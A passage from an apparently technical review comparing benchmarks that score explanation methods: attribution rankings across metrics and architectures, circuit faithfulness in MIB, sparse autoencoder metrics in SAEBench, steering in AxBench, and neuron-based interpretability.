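If every combination of the three weights is equally likely, UNIMP/RECOURSE wins about 64% of the time, ATT/RECOURSE 27% and ATT/HARD-MASK 9%. These figures are not the probability that each planner is best, since nobody has shown that all weightings are equally reasonable. ATT/RECOURSE beats UNIMP/HARD-MASK and UNIMPMOE/HARD-MASK in all three columns, so no choice of weights can put either of those two first.

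## Do rankings of explanation methods hold across metrics and architectures?

The best route planner changed with almost every choice of columns and weights. Using more metrics and models might produce a steadier ranking of explanation methods, and several research groups have built benchmarks large enough to check. Their results differ on which method is best and on whether a ranking from one kind of network applies to another.

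### Seventeen methods under twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, which tests 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics. The models classify ordinary images, 3D medical scans or point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). Each type of data has three datasets and three network designs. That makes 7,560 valid combinations of method, metric, dataset and model, each with 50 scores.

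LATEC turns the scores into rankings by taking the median for each dataset and model, averaging those medians, and ranking the methods separately under each metric. Using medians limits the effect of a few outlier images. Each method gets 11 ranks for faithfulness, 6 for robustness and 3 for complexity, and LATEC reports the average and standard deviation of these ranks.

The table gives average ranks for six of the methods on images, where 1 is best.

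| Method | Faithfulness | Spread of faithfulness ranks | Robustness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Expected Gradients | about 5.7 | about 3.5 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| LRP attention | 7.5 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| LRP | about 12.5 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 6.7 |

LRP attention, which filters a network's attention weights by relevance, ranks first on three faithfulness metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. Its ranks vary more across the faithfulness metrics than ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, which would have a standard deviation of 4.9. An evaluator who used only one or two metrics could have called it the best method or the worst.

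Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They describe it as consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness. That is fair for images, but on point clouds its average ranks are 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness, in the middle of the 14 methods. LIME has the worst average faithfulness on images but the best on point clouds, which have far fewer inputs.

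The size of Expected Gradients' lead in robustness on images also depends on how the metrics are counted. Three of the six are versions of relative stability and rank methods almost identically. Expected Gradients ranks first on all three, but ninth, seventh and sixth on the others. If the three counted as one metric, its average rank would be 5.75, still first but not far ahead of Guided Backpropagation at 6.3.

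LRP ranks first and Expected Gradients last on all three complexity metrics. Klein and colleagues think LRP's complexity is low because it highlights very few pixels and misses important ones, which also makes it unfaithful. But they warn that all three metrics treat each pixel independently, so a coherent region counts as complex just because it contains many pixels. Grad-CAM and the attention methods rank poorly even though their heatmaps look tidier. Because the three metrics share this flaw, their almost perfect agreement doesn't make the result more credible.

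### When metrics agree

LATEC tests whether the metrics agree more than they would by chance. For each method, dataset and model, it uses a Levene test, which compares variances, to check whether the ranks from one criterion's metrics vary significantly less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. For occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods, they passed only about 27% of the time, and 10% would pass by chance at the significance threshold used. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, passed largely because the metrics ranked it near the bottom, so passing doesn't show that a method is good.

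Some of the disagreement comes from metrics that resemble particular methods. Occlusion ranks third under the region perturbation metric, which hides patches of the image much as occlusion does. It ranks sixteenth under pixel flipping and fifteenth under the deletion curve, which remove finer sets of pixels. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion also form a family of metrics that rank methods similarly, while ROAD, which was meant to correct a flaw in that family, is negatively correlated with it. An average over many metrics therefore depends on how many the evaluator included from each family.

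Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) report more agreement in *DocXEval*, the newest of the large benchmarks. They tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on models that read scanned documents. Their eight datasets cover classifying documents, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions. A model may use a document's text, the order and position of the words, and the page image. Before scoring, they added up the attributions within each word or image patch so that a method wouldn't look more concentrated just because it works at a coarser resolution.

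| Criterion | Four leading methods |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
| Complexity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Robustness | Attention rollout, raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |
| Axioms, such as attributions adding up to the output change | LIME, integrated gradients, raw attention, occlusion |

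Raw attention uses the model's attention weights directly, attention rollout combines them across layers, and feature ablation removes one word or patch at a time. Saifullah and colleagues choose occlusion as the most reliable method overall, partly because integrated gradients scattered importance across the whole page. Expected Gradients, which they call GradientSHAP, doesn't rank in the top four on any criterion.

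Five of the faithfulness metrics used by Saifullah and colleagues correlate strongly with one another: AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation, and a measure related to AOPC that uses the area between two deletion curves. Sensitivity-N, which compares summed attributions with the effect of removing random groups of inputs, correlates with these five at about 0.5 to 0.65. Saifullah and colleagues treat these correlations as grounds for confidence.

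This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these metrics all replace words and patches with baseline values and measure the effect, which is nearly how occlusion and feature ablation produce their attributions. The benchmark even uses the same word and patch groupings and the same baseline values for the methods and the metrics. LATEC warns about this overlap, which favors occlusion. If removing a word confuses a model because the gap looks unnatural, occlusion will rank that word highly and score well on the metrics for doing so.

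The leading methods also give conflicting results. For one model that sorts office documents by type, raw attention places up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while integrated gradients highlights mainly the text. Both methods rank in the top four for faithfulness, but at least one must be a poor guide to which input the model relies on.

In DocXEval, three complexity metrics computed from the attribution alone correlate with each other at 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, effective complexity, correlates very weakly with two of them and not at all with the third. LATEC uses the same name for a different score, which agrees almost perfectly with the other complexity metrics there. Only DocXEval's version runs the model, and including the model in the calculation changes the ranking.

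Saifullah and colleagues reject two metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features change in order of attribution, and 0 otherwise. Nearly every explanation scored 0, because a single small reversal is enough for a 0. The version of Infidelity that adds random noise to the input gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention. Neither metric correlated with any other faithfulness metric.

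### Which rank differences are real?

A method can outrank another by a difference too small to matter. To check for this, Saifullah and colleagues rank the methods on each pairing of a dataset with a model and apply a Friedman test, which asks whether the average ranks are further apart than they would be if all the methods were equally good. If they are, they compare every pair of methods with Wilcoxon tests, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Many differences that look large are not significant. On sparseness, for example, most methods are statistically indistinguishable although their average ranks are far apart.

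Even these results may be a little optimistic. The 32 dataset-model pairs come from eight datasets and four models, so they aren't 32 independent trials.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied a Friedman test to a different question, whether methods keep their order across eight image classifiers. They follow it with a Nemenyi test, which gives the smallest difference in average rank that counts as significant:

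$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ the number of classifiers, and $q$ a constant that depends on $k$ and the significance level. With 11 methods, 8 classifiers and $q = 3.22$, the critical difference is 5.34, nearly half the length of the ranking. The test can separate the best method from the worst few, but it can't distinguish second place from fifth. Detecting a difference of two ranks would take about 57 classifiers. Adding images would make each classifier's ranking more precise, but it wouldn't reduce this threshold.

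LATEC's tests between methods treat the metrics as the sample, so they assess whether a difference would hold under other metrics. With only three complexity metrics, this is almost impossible to determine. Even if one method beats another on all three, the exact version of the test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1.

Faithfulness correlation failed most strikingly in the tests by Nishankar and colleagues. Its scores lie between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every classifier, and a Friedman test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). They call the metric uninformative under the standard settings, and they are right for single images. Each score is a correlation over 20 random alterations, and correlations between unrelated lists of 20 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores for individual images vary by 0.22 to 0.25, which is about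 what noise alone would produce.

With noise alone, nearly all averages over 1,000 images should fall within 0.015 of zero, but many are well outside that range. Some differences between methods may therefore be real but reverse from one classifier to the next, which would also produce a non-significant Friedman test.

The settings are a likely cause of the weak signal. Each alteration changes only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, and may barely affect the output. In DocXEval, which removes 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, faithfulness correlation agrees strongly with other metrics.

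### Three answers about architecture

Most evidence about explanation methods comes from convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. If rankings depend on this difference, results from convolutional networks won't reliably apply to vision transformers.

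LATEC's answer is that rankings mostly carry over. Klein and colleagues found only minor differences between the two families, with two exceptions. One is Grad-CAM and its relatives, and the other is LRP, which needs different rules on transformers. Their printed ranks for images make it possible to check how much the exceptions matter. These are the rank correlations between convolutional networks and transformers for the 14 methods that work on both:

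| Criterion | All 14 methods | Without the Grad-CAM family and LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Complexity | 0.89 | 0.88 |

"Minor differences" understates how much the robustness rankings change between architectures. Grad-CAM ties for first on convolutional networks but ranks in the bottom half on transformers, and LRP falls even further. Excluding the methods that moved most was bound to raise the correlation, but the 0.90 for the remaining ten suggests that only a few methods change rank this much.

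In a 2026 workshop paper, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that which explanation method to use depends on both the model's architecture and its training. They tested 11 methods with six metrics on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using three classifiers: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP. CLIP's image encoder has the same transformer design as ViT-Base but learned by matching images with text. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The paper also offers a guide for choosing a method by model and type of image.

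Their rankings agree more across models than the three different winners suggest. When each method's rank is averaged over the six types of image, the rankings correlate at 0.45 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, 0.75 between ResNet-50 and CLIP, and 0.55 between ViT-Base and CLIP. Much of the disagreement between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base is due to SmoothGrad, which falls from first to nearly last. Without it, their correlation is 0.82. These results look a lot like LATEC's, though the two papers draw opposite conclusions.

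The evidence for the detailed recommendations is weak. The guide suggests plain gradients for ultrasound on ResNet-50 because that method had the best average rank there, 3.83 among 11 methods. But there is only one ultrasound dataset, with 156 test images. If all six metrics ranked the 11 methods at random, the best average rank would be about 4. The best average ranks for ultrasound on the three classifiers are 3.83, 3.67 and 4.00, so the differences between methods could be due to chance. Grad-CAM's average rank of 2.17 on ImageNet with ViT-Base is much harder to attribute to chance.

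The August 2026 study by Nishankar and colleagues covers the widest range of designs. It compares ResNet-50 with seven newer networks, including a standard vision transformer, Swin (which restricts attention to local windows) and two sizes of EfficientViT (which uses linear attention, a form that needs less computation). The rankings of methods correlate at 0.35 on average across all pairs of networks, and at only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks don't transfer reliably.

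The 0.35 correlation comes from the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are so large that a random pixel falls inside one about 60% of the time, and both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score 100% on some networks. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell on the object's exact outline, no method scored above 60%. On this metric, VarGrad, a gradient method, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The researchers prefer this second metric, but they calculated the correlation with the first. Both metrics measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

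### Metrics, methods or settings?

All three explain part of the dispute. The choice of metric can be separated out using the Friedman results, because the test statistic $\chi^2$ also determines the average rank correlation between networks:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

For the Pointing Game, this gives (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, the figure in the paper. The same calculation for the other metrics shows how much the answer varies:

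| Metric | $\chi^2$ | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity (robustness) | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

Rankings of the same 11 methods across the same eight networks can be fairly stable or completely unrelated, depending on the metric. Sparseness rankings transfer best, but Nishankar and colleagues caution that sparseness partly reflects each method's resolution, which is much the same on every network. A noisy metric, by contrast, produces low correlations even if the methods' true order never changes. LATEC averages over 11 faithfulness metrics and three datasets before comparing network families, which cancels some of the noise, so part of the gap between its 0.72 and the 0.35 here comes from the difference in averaging.

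The choice of metric also explains why Expected Gradients looks robust in one benchmark and fragile in another. In LATEC, it has the best average robustness on images but ranks only seventh of 17 methods on max-sensitivity, which measures the largest change in the explanation under small changes to the input. Nishankar and colleagues use max-sensitivity as their only robustness metric, and in their benchmark Expected Gradients scores significantly worse than the leader, RISE.

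Kowsar and colleagues report that faithfulness hardly differs between methods while robustness differs greatly, and conclude that the two are separate properties. Their choice of metric may have misled them. Their evidence is a plot of infidelity computed with random noise, as in DocXEval, where infidelity also failed to separate most methods. Their insertion scores on ResNet-50 range from 0.149 to 0.630, so faithfulness varies a great deal when measured by insertion.

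The Grad-CAM family is the clearest source of disagreement. Leaving Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ out of the Pointing Game results raises the average correlation between networks from 0.35 to about 0.60. These methods are vulnerable because they build the heatmap from a single internal layer and assume that each position in that layer corresponds to the same part of the image. In EfficientViT, attention has already mixed information from the whole image by that layer. Grad-CAM scores 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, below the success rate of a random pixel, and does almost as badly on the exact outlines.

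Grad-CAM++ can also become unstable when every patch affects every other, because it weights each position by a fraction whose denominator can then come close to zero, making the weights very large. On 100 images with the standard vision transformer, its max-sensitivity had a median of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, because its explanations were very unstable for a minority of images, with a worst score of 523. On Swin, where attention is local, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. LATEC's medians would hide most of this failure, while a mean makes it look more common than it is.

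For transformers, the name "Grad-CAM" covers several procedures, because the user has to choose which layer to read and how to turn patches back into an image. Klein and colleagues take absolute values because the heatmaps would otherwise often be empty. Nishankar and colleagues got an average max-sensitivity of 1.94 for Grad-CAM on the standard vision transformer with one implementation and 0.27 with another. This sevenfold difference comes from the software alone and is large enough to change the ranking. Such differences may help explain why Grad-CAM is the best method on ViT-Base for Kowsar and colleagues but ranks only in the middle for faithfulness on LATEC's transformers.

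"Architecture" also means different things in different studies. LATEC's image transformer uses ordinary attention, so its finding that rankings mostly carry over doesn't cover the linear attention on which Grad-CAM fails. Rankings can also change within one family of architectures. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. The rankings differed widely between networks, between datasets, and between removing the most and the least relevant pixels first. ROAD, designed to make those two orders of removal agree, did no better than simple baselines once the models and datasets became more varied.

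They combine the results into one leaderboard by counting how often each method beats each of the others. A method that wins 75% of its comparisons with another gets a lead of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 points over it, and they fit the final scores to these leads. The leaderboard shows which methods usually win, but unlike LATEC's standard deviations, it doesn't show how much the results varied.

Rankings were very consistent when Duan and colleagues compared snapshots of the same network from different points in a training run. Snapshots from one run have a lot in common, so this doesn't show whether the rankings would hold with a new random seed. But it suggests that the differences in rankings between networks and datasets aren't just measurement noise, which would have changed the snapshots' rankings too. A developer who has tested explanation methods on a network can probably keep the ranking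 after training that network a little longer, but should repeat the test after switching to another architecture or dataset.

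## How are explanations of a model's internal parts scored?

An attribution can show which words a language model relied on, but not what the model did with them. Researchers try to show this with two other kinds of explanation, which describe the model's internal parts. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers score both for faithfulness, sparsity and usefulness, but they calculate the scores differently than for input features.

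### From one circuit to a curve

A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". To test a circuit for this task, the evaluator runs the model on this sentence but replaces the activation of every component outside the circuit with its activation on another sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the apple. Unlike the black patches that replace deleted pixels, these are values the model produces itself, though a mixture of activations from two sentences may still be unusual.

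Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose $m$ is 3 for the full model, −3 when every component is replaced, and 1.5 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

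Wang and colleagues, who introduced this task in 2023, also wanted circuits to be complete and minimal. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model when the evaluator removes the same components from both. It is minimal if every component in it makes a difference. These criteria can conflict when a model has redundant components. If a model takes the larger of two equal signals, a circuit with only the first signal is perfectly faithful. If the evaluator removes that signal from both, the model still works because it has the second signal, but the circuit fails, so it is incomplete. Adding the second signal makes the circuit complete but also larger, without making it more faithful. In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that took over when others were removed.

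Faithfulness also depends on how many components the researcher includes. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They plot faithfulness against $k$, the share of connections included, and report two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

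The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when a method finds components that help with the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size behave exactly like the model, including any tendencies that hurt its performance.

CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits unhelpful components can outperform the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), published seven months later, reports one method with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model. No single series of circuits could earn both scores, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 would give a CMD of at least 2.20. The method must have selected different connections for each metric, so leading on both doesn't mean it found one circuit that is good in both senses.

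Neither area measures completeness, and minimality affects both less than the curve suggests. Circuits with at most a tenth of the connections contribute only a tenth of the area. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with less than 3% of the connections and everything with more, its CMD would be about 0.03, close to the best scores in the benchmark, even though 3% of a model's connections may be far more than anyone could study.

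### Which methods find the best circuits?

MIB uses the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It tests four language models with up to 8 billion parameters and adds a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit.

The most direct method, exact patching, replaces one connection's activation at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from gradients, which takes far less computation. Its EAP-IG variants average over several steps, as integrated gradients does. UGS learns which connections it can switch off without changing the output. IFR keeps connections whose two ends carry similar vectors, without intervening on the model. The table gives CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column shows how well each method separates the connections in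 the known circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
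| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs first overall. Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, even though EAP-IG only approximates it. They suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time misses the effect of removing many at once. EAP-IG also measures connections one at a time, so the shortage of examples is probably the more important reason.

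The known circuit supports only part of this ranking. On that circuit, EAP-IG-inputs ties for sixth of ten methods with IFR, which does badly on the other tests. In the CMD columns, EAP scores better when it uses the same replacement values as the evaluation than when it uses averages. On the known circuit, averages do slightly better (0.78 against 0.73), so some of the lead in the CMD columns may come from matching the evaluation. Results from one small artificial model are not conclusive, but it is the only model in the benchmark whose correct circuit is known.

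The 2025 shared task invited researchers to beat these results, and three teams entered eight circuit methods. Averaging the scores of four methods lowered CMD from 0.05 to 0.04 on multiple choice with Qwen-2.5. Another entry used two new selection rules and discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. It matched or nearly matched the best scores on the names task, but its CMD on multiple choice with Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

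MIB's second track scores hypotheses about where a model stores one step of its reasoning. For 17 + 25, the hypothesis might be that certain features hold the carried 1. The evaluator copies those features from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25 and checks whether the answer changes from 42 to 32. Accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn its features, did best. On the easier science questions with Gemma-2, it averaged 88% across layers for the feature holding the answer. Choosing among the raw coordinates of the activation vector gave 82%, choosing among SAE features 70%, and swapping the whole vector 63%.

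Raw coordinates scored higher on average than SAE features in every such comparison that Mueller and colleagues report, though sometimes by only a point or two. No method scored well on the carried 1 in addition. The models may add without carrying, in which case the low scores are correct and are evidence against the hypothesis that the models carry, rather than against the methods.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

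An SAE encodes an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $h$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it. In the basic design:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the features. Evaluators measure sparsity by $L_0$, the average number of active features per token. This is a simple count, unlike the scores that measure how evenly an attribution spreads its credit. For faithfulness, they put $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$ and compute the share of performance recovered:

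$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss when predicting the next token, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the SAE recovers 97% of the performance, even though a rise of 0.3 in the loss typically cuts the probability of the correct token by about a quarter. The percentage is high mainly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much.

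Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction, so a fair comparison holds $L_0$ fixed. Even then, a bad dictionary can score well. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation its own feature, which would reconstruct everything perfectly with an $L_0$ of 1 but explain nothing.

Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, called absorption. An SAE with the features "pig" and "mammal" activates both to represent a pig. If the second feature instead means "mammal except pig", the SAE activates only one. The representation is sparser and just as accurate, but anyone who uses the second feature to find mammals will miss the pigs.

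### Did better reconstruction predict better results?

SAEBench adds seven other metrics to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction:

| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict when it will be active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one or a few features identify a known concept? |
| Absorption | Does a general feature fail where a more specific one has taken over? |
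| RAVEL | Can an edit move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can removing features stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing one class's features affect only that class? |

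Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. At an $L_0$ below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features at several levels, still scored best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at the sparsities people normally use. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction for every design, but made absorption worse and usually lowered SCR for all designs except Matryoshka.

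ReLU came last on reconstruction and trailed on most of the other metrics, so reconstruction was a fairly good guide to the worst design, but not to the best. No value of $L_0$ was best on every metric. Fewer active features often helped people understand them, while more helped with RAVEL, TPP and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an $L_0$ of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and decline to combine the metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

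Two of the metrics behind Matryoshka's success, SCR and TPP, now look unreliable, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises researchers to stop using them. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and compared each metric with how closely the learned features matched the known ones. Sparse probing tracked the match well, with correlations up to 0.87. With ten features removed, TPP's correlation was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65, but a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

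These tests assume that activations are sums of a few separate features, as SAEs do. But SCR and TPP have problems on a real language model too. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training were making the SAEs worse. Matryoshka's wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing are better evidence, though Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric and couldn't run RAVEL on artificial data.

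Noise makes small improvements hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction can therefore be measured precisely, but it doesn't reliably predict usefulness, and most of the metrics closer to usefulness are too noisy to separate similar designs. More data makes sparse probing more sensitive. A version with 113 datasets can detect a difference of 0.004 in accuracy from single runs, while SAEBench's original version, with five datasets, can detect only differences of 0.035 or more.

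SAEs also do poorly on two of the earlier criteria. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. In a kind of sanity check, Korznikov and colleagues found that random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. This result weakens even sparse probing as evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

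### Steering a model with its features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an internal explanation lets someone control the model, which is closer to actionability in the sense of making a change and testing its effect. Each test used 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to detect text containing a concept and then steer the model to include that concept in answers to unrelated instructions.

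A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer scoring 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. Using the harmonic mean matters because steering harder made every method worse at following instructions. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it.

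| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered the model best, by a wide margin. The same paper's ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks, came closest among the methods that edit activations. Difference in means, which just subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, beat the SAEs on both tests.

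Detection scores predicted steering scores poorly. The linear probe was nearly the best detector in the table and the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The gain in detection probably means that many of the published labels fitted their features badly. The detection test also seems fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

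Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the feature labels made SAEs look worse at steering than they are. They relabelled features by matching them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. On several forums, the relabelled features' steering scores were about as high as LoRA's in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

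This shows that some SAE features steer well, but AxBench tested steering towards concepts fixed in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen instead kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may therefore find no good feature for it. The LoRA score was also measured on AxBench's concepts, not the new labels. Prompting improved on the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Sparser SAEs, with low $L_0$, steered about as well as those with high $L_0$.

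### Are neurons sparse enough already?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. These neurons are the hidden units of a model's feed-forward layers (MLPs). Each one adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. MIB's raw coordinates are instead positions in a hidden vector, such as the running state, so its results don't establish whether MLP neurons are useful.

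*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. That would remove much of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because keeping all the neurons reproduces the model exactly. Using neurons also avoids a learned dictionary, which can change from one training run to the next. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went further and argued that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks.

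Whether neurons count as sparse depends on whether one measures the share of neurons needed or the number. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one model. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer, or 7.8%, raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

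The number of active neurons matters more to a reader, because each one is another thing to understand. By that measure, 320 neurons per layer is worse than the 50 to 150 active features that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. This comparison is rough because the neuron test prunes every layer, while SAEBench replaces the activations at one point in the model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret when one looks at what they add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and added "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model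 get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so an explanation of one fact can still be long even if every neuron in it makes sense.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on the same two tasks as AxBench, detection and steering. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons from descriptions and example passages, without training anything. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered about as well as trained methods.

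## Must a gain on one criterion cost another?

In SAEBench, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for every SAE design except Matryoshka. That exception suggests a better design could avoid the trade-off. For some pairs of criteria, however, there is a proof that no method can always satisfy both.

Two columns of a scorecard can conflict for at least three reasons:

- **A proof.** Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution can both point everyone towards a change that helps them and vary smoothly from one input to the next.
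- **The data.** Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, made Shapley values more robust on a set of hospital records, and the attributions became less concentrated. On two other datasets the same procedure cost nothing in concentration.
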